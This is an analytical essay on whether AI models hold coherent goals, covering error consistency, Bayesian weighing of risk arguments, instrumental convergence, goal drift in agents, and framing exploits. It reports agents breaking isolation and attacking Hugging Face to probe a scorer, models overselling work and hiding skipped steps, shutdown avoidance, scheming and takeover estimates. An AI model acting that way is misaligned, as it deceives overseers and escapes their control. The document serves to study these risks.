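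Other recent work has found that errors mostly repeat. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to answer incorrectly on the second set if it had been wrong on the first than if it had been right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not chance.

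These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, and each error happens independently by chance. The probability of an error on the second version is then about 43% after an error on the first and 3.6% after a correct answer, a ratio of nearly 12. To show that a model has a false belief, one would have to check that it gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

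*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) measures how consistently models fail when they have to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time across models. With so many possible sequences, this could hardly happen by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its wrong sequence 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. Newer models can therefore fail very consistently, at least in visual tasks.

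The link with reasoning length may not extend to other kinds of coherence either. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether seven frontier models' probability estimates are consistent with each other. For example, the probability that a flight is late should equal the average of its probabilities in good and bad weather, weighted by how likely each kind of weather is. When different wording made a model reason for longer about the same question, its estimates became neither more nor less coherent.

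### Why consistent errors need not come from a goal

The image task shows why it is risky to infer a model's goals from the pattern of its errors. A model that reports the same wrong colours every time is probably misreading the picture in the same way, and has no goal of reporting those colours. Yet Hägele and colleagues' measure would count these errors largely as bias, which their paper associates with consistently pursuing a wrong objective.

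The reverse mistake is also possible, because an agent with a consistent goal can produce very different outcomes. For example, an agent might always try to copy itself to another computer but be a poor programmer. One attempt crashes, another fills up the disk and a third succeeds. An observer who recorded only these outcomes might call the agent a hot mess. To find the goal, the observer would have to check whether the attempts were all aimed at the same result.

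How consistently a model fails also depends on whether its developers trained it towards the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments, because a right answer or a passing test is very nearly what the developers wanted. Where the second gap isn't negligible, they expect it to remain as models become more capable, while the variance and the first gap shrink towards zero, so that it eventually makes up most of the error. A very capable model trained on a badly chosen objective would then fail consistently by doing what its training rewarded.

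## Does inconsistency count against the risk argument?

Inconsistent answers count against the risk argument only if they are more likely when the argument is wrong than when it is right. They bear most directly on the claim that sufficiently capable AI will have coherent preferences, which is one step in the argument. That claim is about advanced systems, so even someone certain of it should expect some inconsistency in weaker ones.

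Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Write $H$ for the coherence claim and $E$ for the evidence:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose someone starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.30. They think that today's models would be inconsistent with probability 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. After finding inconsistency, they should give the claim a probability of

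$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.24}{0.905} \approx 0.27$$

The numbers are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones. But the change will be small for anyone who thinks both views predict much the same thing about today's models.

### Why the trend matters more than a snapshot

The coherence claim predicts that preferences become more coherent as systems become more capable. Suppose the same person thinks that the chance of finding inconsistency and also no rise in coherence with capability is 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.70 if it is false. Finding both would take the probability from 0.30 to

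$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.30}{0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 0.16$$

The trend could also favour the claim. On the same numbers, the chance of finding inconsistency that shrinks with capability is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 if it is false. Such a finding would raise the probability of the claim to about 0.46. The same level of inconsistency in a model can therefore be evidence for or against the claim, depending on how inconsistent earlier models were.

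Coherence rises from very weak models to competent ones, but that may only be because the competent ones understand the questions. A rise among strong models would be much better evidence for the claim, but the results for those models conflict. For now, someone using these numbers should probably stay fairly close to 0.30.

### The case that inconsistency counts

Language models can already finish software tasks that take an expert days, and their makers have strong commercial reasons to remove wasteful behaviour. If capability or competition strongly pushed systems towards coherent preferences, we should by now see coherence increase among competent models, as well as between weak models and competent ones.

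A defender of the claim can reply that it concerns later systems, but each new generation of models that is also inconsistent makes the claim less likely. Suppose the probability of inconsistency in each generation is 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. Five independent findings of inconsistency would then lower the claim's probability from 0.30 to about 0.15. Successive generations aren't independent, since developers train them in similar ways, so the real drop would be smaller. Still, a defender ought to say at roughly what level of capability the inconsistency should disappear.

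Consistency also requires something of people who worry about AI. Anyone who took Mazeika and colleagues' coherent utilities as a warning has to take a failure of coherence as some reassurance. This follows from the mathematics, because the probability before a test must equal the average of the possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first example, the chance of finding coherent preferences was

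$$0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

and finding them would have raised the probability of the claim from 0.30 to 0.63. Finding inconsistency lowers it only to 0.27, because inconsistency was the expected result. The reassurance is real, but it is much smaller than the alarm would have been.

### The case that it does not

Training may mainly shape behaviour that customers pay for, such as writing working software. Hardly anyone needs a model to consistently rank saving an alligator against ten minutes of human happiness, so a system could become extremely capable while remaining inconsistent about such matters.

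Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to whatever goals a model acts on. Zhou and Ackerman's models, for instance, wrote no better when a prize they ranked highly was at stake. Suppose there is only one chance in four that forced-choice answers reflect goals a model would act on. If they don't, suppose we would find inconsistency with no upward trend half the time, whether or not the coherence claim is true. The likelihoods are then

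$$0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.45 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.55$$

and the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26 instead of 0.16. The same discount applies to coherent answers. Nobody can dismiss the surveys when models do badly on them and cite them when models do well.

A further reason is that an agent can pursue one goal steadily within a task while its answers vary from one task to the next. Some existing measurements bear on whether current agents do this.

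### How long can agents pursue one goal?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that completes such a task has pursued one goal through many steps.

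The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length was doubling every 3.6 months.

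The exact time horizons are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's older set of tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours. The newer set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

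Agents do much worse at ordinary work than at METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes their performance on the company's own research as uneven, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

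The agents may have failed these tasks without losing track of their goals. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its research, and the staff found none of the designs good enough. An agent might work steadily on a design for hours and still produce a bad one because its judgement is poor. Success on a long task requires both ability and coherence throughout, so a time horizon is closer to a lower bound on how long an agent can keep pursuing a goal.

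METR's results for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that losing the thread at random wasn't its main problem. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had gone astray at random in half of its attempts, all six would have had the same result on only

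$$2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 3\%$$

of tasks. Most of its failures must have depended on the task, such as a step it couldn't do.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

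A goal can cause serious harm even if it lasts only as long as the task. Surveys of how a model ranks hypothetical outcomes are unlikely to reveal such a goal, because it comes from the task and from how the agent expects its work to be judged. Inconsistent survey answers are therefore only weak evidence against this kind of harm.

### Can different goals favour the same means?

An agent whose goals change might still behave predictably if most of those goals call for the same means. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that some things help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists resources and the preservation of one's existing goals as examples. It also repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's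 remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. If one path open to an agent offers a copy of everything on a second path, plus more, then the first path is the best choice for more goals than the second.

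Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which lets it choose among three. If the values of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With $n$ outcomes on the right, the probability is $n/(n+1)$. If going left means shutting down and going right means carrying on, most random goals favour carrying on.

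Now suppose the agent gets a new random goal every morning. Nobody could predict which outcome it will aim for, but it will still go right on about three days out of four. It also has reason to go right if it must choose a path today without knowing tomorrow's goal, provided it wants to be able to achieve that goal. Going right gives it a 3/4 chance of having the outcome it will want available, compared with 1/4 for going left. Similarly, members of a parliament who disagree about how to spend public money can still agree to collect it.

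Critics have disputed the step from this mathematics to a prediction about AI. Gallow objects that random desires only bias agents towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. In the example, a quarter of goals favour going left. Developers also don't choose goals at random. If they trained agents to value shutting down on request above everything else, the 3/4 would no longer apply. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the problem by arguing that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, without assuming any distribution over goals. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

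Power can also be hard to compare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal. A laboratory gives more power than a newspaper to an agent that wants to cure a disease, and less to one that wants to win an election. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would help with both goals.

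The risk argument also depends on how much power AI would seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI would seek that kind of control, and it isn't enough to show that some resources are useful for most goals.

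Inconsistency widens the gap. An agent whose goal lasts a day has little use for resources that take ten years to become useful, and whatever it gathers may serve a different goal tomorrow. The theorem that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites also concerns optimal policies, so it applies only if each goal stays fixed while the agent pursues it. Changing goals are compatible with grabbing computing power or avoiding shutdown during a task, but much less so with a long-term plan to take over the world, unless the goals change rarely or the agent manages to stop them changing.

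### What each explanation of the inconsistency implies

How much the inconsistency counts also depends on its cause. If a model has one ranking and makes random errors, the inconsistency is almost no evidence against the coherence claim. An agent that steps towards its goal 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time will be about 80 steps closer after 100 steps. Errors like these slow the agent down but don't change its goal, and greater capability would probably reduce them. They might even hide a goal that would be easier to detect in a more capable model.

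Missing preferences count more heavily against the risk argument. An agent with a preferential gap between two options has no reason to pursue one over the other, and work by Thornley and Petersen suggests that a capable agent could keep such gaps without being exploited. Evidence of widespread gaps in strong models would directly undermine the prediction that advanced AI will have complete preferences. But a model with no preference between a pet parrot and a kayak might still have a firm preference about its own shutdown. To assess the risk argument, researchers would need to look for gaps in models' preferences about shutdown, resources and changes to their goals.

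If a model has several rankings, each could be coherent, and the danger depends on what they have in common and how long each stays active. A model with five rankings that agree only on the value of avoiding shutdown would still tend to avoid shutdown. A rare ranking can also matter, because companies run many copies of the same model. If a dangerous ranking were active in one of every 10,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 dangerous ones. It would be harder for the copies in those conversations to carry out a joint plan, because almost every other copy they interacted with would have different aims. Having several rankings therefore weakens the argument that a single, unified AI will pursue one goal, but not the argument that models will repeatedly cause local harm.

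None of the three explanations accounts for all the inconsistency that Chawla et al. and Ajayi et al. measured. A single pair of likelihoods for "inconsistency" therefore mixes cases that should affect the coherence claim quite differently. Better evidence about the cause would be more useful than another demonstration that models contradict themselves.

### Which risk arguments need coherent preferences?

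The coherence claim supports only some of the reasons to worry about AI. Other routes to harm need a different kind of consistency, or none:

| Route to harm | What has to stay consistent | Effect of inconsistent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A system pursues one goal in every situation | Its trade-offs between many outcomes, over a long time | Make it less likely |
| A system hides an aim until it can act on it | That aim, from training until the opportunity | Make it slightly less likely |
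| An agent does harm in order to complete a task | The goal of the task, until the task ends | Hardly matter |
| A system makes bad work look good | A habit, across many tasks | Hardly matter |
| A person uses a system to do harm | Its obedience to that person | Hardly matter |
| A system behaves erratically in a dangerous job | Nothing | Make it more likely |

The second row is the hardest to judge. A system that schemes must care about something long enough to wait for it, so frequent changes of goal would make scheming harder. But it doesn't need complete or transitive preferences. It could still scheme with circular preferences among fruits and no preferences about most of the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues tested, as long as one aim persisted and outweighed the rest.

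In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, bases its case on capability rather than preference axioms. More capable systems can do more reasoning that humans can't see, which makes it easier for them to deceive their developers without being caught. People will also give them more important work and check it less. If a system works against its developers, greater ability makes it more likely to succeed. The last two points would hold even for a system with badly inconsistent preferences, but the first involves strategic deception, which needs a lasting aim.

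The post also roughly estimates the risk if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AI that triples the speed of AI research, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. This rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AI that can only just fully automate the research. The post presents these figures as guesses, but they depend on what the systems can do, not on whether a utility function fits their answers.

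Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the habit in the fourth row of the table. Its author worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and found that these models often oversold their work on difficult tasks, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When given a small research project, for example, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its write-up. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't. The author attributes most of this to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, and doesn't think a coherent misaligned goal explains it.

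These models are no longer the newest, and the author thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be much smaller within a year. The author expected it to last longest on tasks that are very hard to check, including much AI safety research. If people hand that research to systems that make poor work look good, they might deploy a dangerous successor because they wrongly believe it is safe. This could happen without any system having a stable goal. The post also describes a more direct path to a takeover, in which models learn to seek the appearance of success over longer and longer periods, and eventually tamper with anything people might later use to judge them. That path can start from a kludge, but by the end it looks a lot like the steady pursuit of one goal, so evidence against coherence does count against it.

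AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so even a large change in the probability of the coherence claim may have a modest effect on the total risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and half of that risk is proportional to the probability of the coherence claim. If that probability drops from 0.30 to 0.27, the total risk falls to 9.5%. If it drops to 0.16, the total falls to about 7.7%, before adding any risk from accidents that an inconsistent system might cause.

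## How do an agent's values shift during use?

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its context grows to include more of the conversation, its own answers, documents and the results of its actions. So its hundredth answer can differ from its first even if nobody has retrained the model or tried to influence it.

Earlier answers alone can shift a model's judgements. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a meal was healthy or a piece of code was ready for use. Some judgements came after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of them the same. This history moved the next verdict towards the prevailing answer by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model was already uncertain. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Even an evenly split history pushed the models somewhat towards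 "no", so imitation doesn't fully explain the shift.

### Talking and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found larger shifts on moral and political questions. They asked a model a question, gave it a task, then asked the question again. They recorded both the model's stated beliefs, such as support for veganism, and its behaviour when it had to act through software tools, such as choosing a vegan restaurant.

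Two of the tasks involved deliberate argument about safety questions and moral dilemmas. In the debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince another. In the other two tasks, models did ordinary work, either reading a political text of up to 80,000 words or researching a political topic on the web. Afterwards the models answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

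The table gives the share of stated beliefs that changed, then the share of behaviour that changed. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
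| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The 1.7% shift in GPT-5's stated political beliefs after research suggests that chance rarely changed those answers, but its answers to moral dilemmas could be less stable.

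Stated beliefs and behaviour didn't always change together. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

### Does an agent keep the goal it was given?

Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received emails and news articles in favour of the opposing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without this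 pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to cutting emissions almost perfectly after 64. Agents were worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

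Most of the drift disappeared when a meaningless passage of the same length replaced the temporary phase, so losing track of an instruction far back in the text probably wasn't the main cause. When random strings replaced the agent's past replies, drift increased with the number of those replies. Agents may therefore be copying the pattern of what they appear to have done before, but the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

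Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models and a score that lets an agent recover:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the agent's goal at step $t$, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the opposing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with a 70–30 split scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

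The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two tested with and without reasoning. All of them showed zero or near-zero drift through 30 steps of pressure, and only GPT-4o-mini drifted. So models have become better at keeping a goal, which fits the view that capable systems will pursue goals consistently. But these goals came from a prompt, so the result doesn't show that the models have lasting goals of their own.

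### Taking over a drifted agent's history

The same models did much worse when they continued from another model's history. GPT-4o-mini drifted for 30 steps, and each newer model then continued from that history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the history included 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

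Part of this was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. The results also varied a lot between runs.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the team rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but Claude with reasoning usually switched. An agent can therefore look consistent because it is repeating its earlier behavior, even when its operator wants something else.

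### What changes in a long coding session?

The trading tests are artificial, whereas *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) collected 57 long sessions of people doing real work with AI agents, mostly on software. It copied the context at various points, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, it asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

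Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an AI assistant's usual manner. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. In one example, a model's answer after the filler was that it had no favourite programming language, but its answer after the coding session was Python.

In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on questions about themselves and coding. Among six models that drifted clearly, the average gap was 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user, 0.42 on questions about preferences, and only 0.09 on questions about identity, such as "Who are you?" Answers to simple factual questions hardly changed. The models' tone and expressed preferences had shifted, but their descriptions of what they were had stayed much the same. If a model first denies having a favourite programming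 language and later names Python, its stated preference clearly depends on when someone asks, but it hasn't exchanged one value for another.

The coding session had mixed effects on the models' work. When the researchers asked for a single computer command with no explanation, the four Anthropic models often added an explanation after the session. Several other companies' models followed the format but gave much longer answers. When the models continued the same task with tools, their next action was more accurate with the session's history than with history from an unrelated task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to useful information in the history, such as file names and error messages, rather than to drift.

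The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which judge scores the sessions. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap across all 57 sessions was 0.17 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The gap also varies widely among newer models. By the main judge's scores, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

A short reminder that it had no aesthetic preferences restored the model's usual manner almost completely. This is unsurprising, since that statement is close to the answer that scores well. Reminders about unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, also helped somewhat.

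### Does drift level off?

The gap in the coding sessions was already there at the first measurement, and it declined slightly afterwards. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in general tends to settle at a stable level. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token were from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard for sticking to the user's goal. Call this divergence $D_t$ at turn $t$. Their model of how it changes is

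$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g$ is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is random variation within fixed limits, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If $g$ pushes high values down and low values up, divergence stays around an equilibrium $D^*$, where the expected change is zero.

To estimate the equilibrium, the team fitted a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, which gives $D^* = -a/b$. In one test, models had to rewrite a passage in a fixed academic format over eight turns while new instructions pushed them towards a chattier style. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, so $D^*$ was about 14.8. The line predicts that a divergence of 20 will change by 15.5 − 1.05 × 20 = −5.5 on the next turn, falling to 14.5, and that a divergence of 10 will rise to 15.0.

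The prediction is about 15 in both cases, so the current divergence is almost no help in predicting the next one. Random variation around a fixed average, independent from turn to turn, would also give a slope near −1. The data therefore suggest that divergence didn't build up, but they are weak evidence that something pulls it back. The fit for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders contradicts the theory. Its $b$ was −2.44, which implies that each departure from the equilibrium leads to one 1.44 times as large on the other side. Eight turns may be too few to estimate the line.

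Reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in a second test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline. But in the rewriting test, Llama 3.1 70B's estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders.

Other studies also find effects that don't accumulate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activations along a direction that separates the usual assistant from other characters. The models moved away from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but the paper attributes their position mainly to the user's latest message, not to their earlier position. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, even when nobody was steering them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people with assigned values, and only 1.9% of those played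 by GPT-4o drifted by the paper's stricter measure.

Behaviour under pressure seems less likely to level off quickly. It kept changing in Geng and colleagues' persuasion task, and agents in the trading simulation drifted more when they had pursued a temporary goal for longer. Behaviour can also settle at a bad level. An agent whose trading score settles at 0.5 has stopped drifting, but as much of its money is invested against its goal as for it.

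### When is a shift a fault?

A shift is appropriate if the context contains a relevant reason for it and the shift is no larger than that reason justifies. An agent trying to cut emissions should sell a company's shares when it learns that the company hid its pollution. But ten earlier verdicts on other people's lunches are no reason to judge the next lunch more harshly. The shift in the coding sessions also looks like a fault by this standard, because shuffled and unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the real history did.

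Books and arguments are harder to judge, since they may contain good reasons to change an answer. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and 83% to 90% after reading them without the relevant sentences. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. However, the relevant sentences alone changed 77% to 90% of the answers, so they were nearly sufficient too. A careful reader would also expect a partisan book to leave out the other side's arguments, and would discount it for that reason.

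Sometimes the context brings out a value the model already had. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favour one value over another across 12 tasks, with comments in the code supporting the other value. When the instruction was to skip a security check for speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini initially complied, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The other two models rarely drifted in either direction on this pair of values.

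Whether disobedience of this kind is a fault depends on the instruction and on who is entitled to change it. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. They score any move in that direction as drift, though many people would consider it an improvement. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct and better able to keep up a deception.

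### Why unforeseen shifts are dangerous

A shift between two acceptable values can still do harm, because people arrange their work around the value they expect. Suppose a company would be happy to use a coding agent that puts speed first, with a person checking its code for security holes. It instead chooses an equally acceptable agent that puts security first, so it skips that check. If the agent starts to favour speed halfway through the project, nobody will be checking its code for security holes.

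Switching itself can also cost money. Suppose an investor would accept either a low-emission portfolio or a high-profit one, and replacing one with the other costs 1% of the portfolio's value. An agent that switches four times turns $100 million into about $96 million, before any gains or losses on the stocks. The agent's preferences may be transitive at every moment, but the investor still loses money, much as the victim of a money pump does.

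Testing an agent before release can't reveal every shift in values that a long history might cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long-running tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it paused access until it added new tests and monitoring of whole runs. The failures may not have involved a change in values, but tests could just as easily miss such a change if it appeared only after hours of work.

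Predictable drift is much easier to manage than unpredictable drift. An operator who knows that an agent starts to drift after 16 steps can restart it after 15. That precaution fails if the next run drifts at step 3, or if the agent starts with the history of another agent that has already drifted.

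## Can others exploit an agent whose choices depend on framing?

Values that drift during a long task can cost a user money even if nobody intended it. A trader who knows which wording changes an agent's choices could deliberately use that wording to profit. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models will always have this kind of weakness, because a system that predicts the next word is bound to make inconsistent bets and circular choices.

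The argument has four steps:

1. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, then either outputs the likeliest answer or draws one at random.
2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities depend on what the sentences mean. The model should be as likely to answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as "no" to "Is A not true?"
3. The model is uncertain. It learned from text whose writers disagree, so it spreads its probability over several hypotheses or several rankings.
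4. When the model turns this spread into single answers, one question at a time, the answers contradict each other.

Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model has three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Model's likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |

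Each hypothesis is consistent, since its probabilities for A and B add up to its probability for "A or B". But the model's most likely answers don't add up, because P2 and P3 both give 30% for "A or B" and together outweigh P1. If a winning bet pays $100, the model will buy a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model is certain to lose $40. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which do add up.

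For choices, the model's probabilities are spread over rankings of the options. Even if each ranking is consistent, together they can produce a cycle, as majority votes can. In Goldstein's example, the model favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 60%. If it always outputs the most likely answer, a trader can lead it around the cycle and charge a small fee for every swap.

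### Does uncertainty always lead to exploitation?

The examples show that an uncertain model can make circular choices, but not that every uncertain model does. A model with one score for each option and some random error, as in Thurstone's formula, is uncertain, yet its most likely answers never form a circle. So whether choices are circular depends on how the model spreads its probability.

A model that draws its answers at random can be exploited more reliably. Suppose it picks A over B 95% of the time, and a one-cent fee is too small to change that. On average, a trader needs about 20 offers before the model pays a cent to swap A for B, and about one more before it pays another cent to swap back. The trader earns two cents from about 21 offers, which is worthwhile only if making an offer costs almost nothing.

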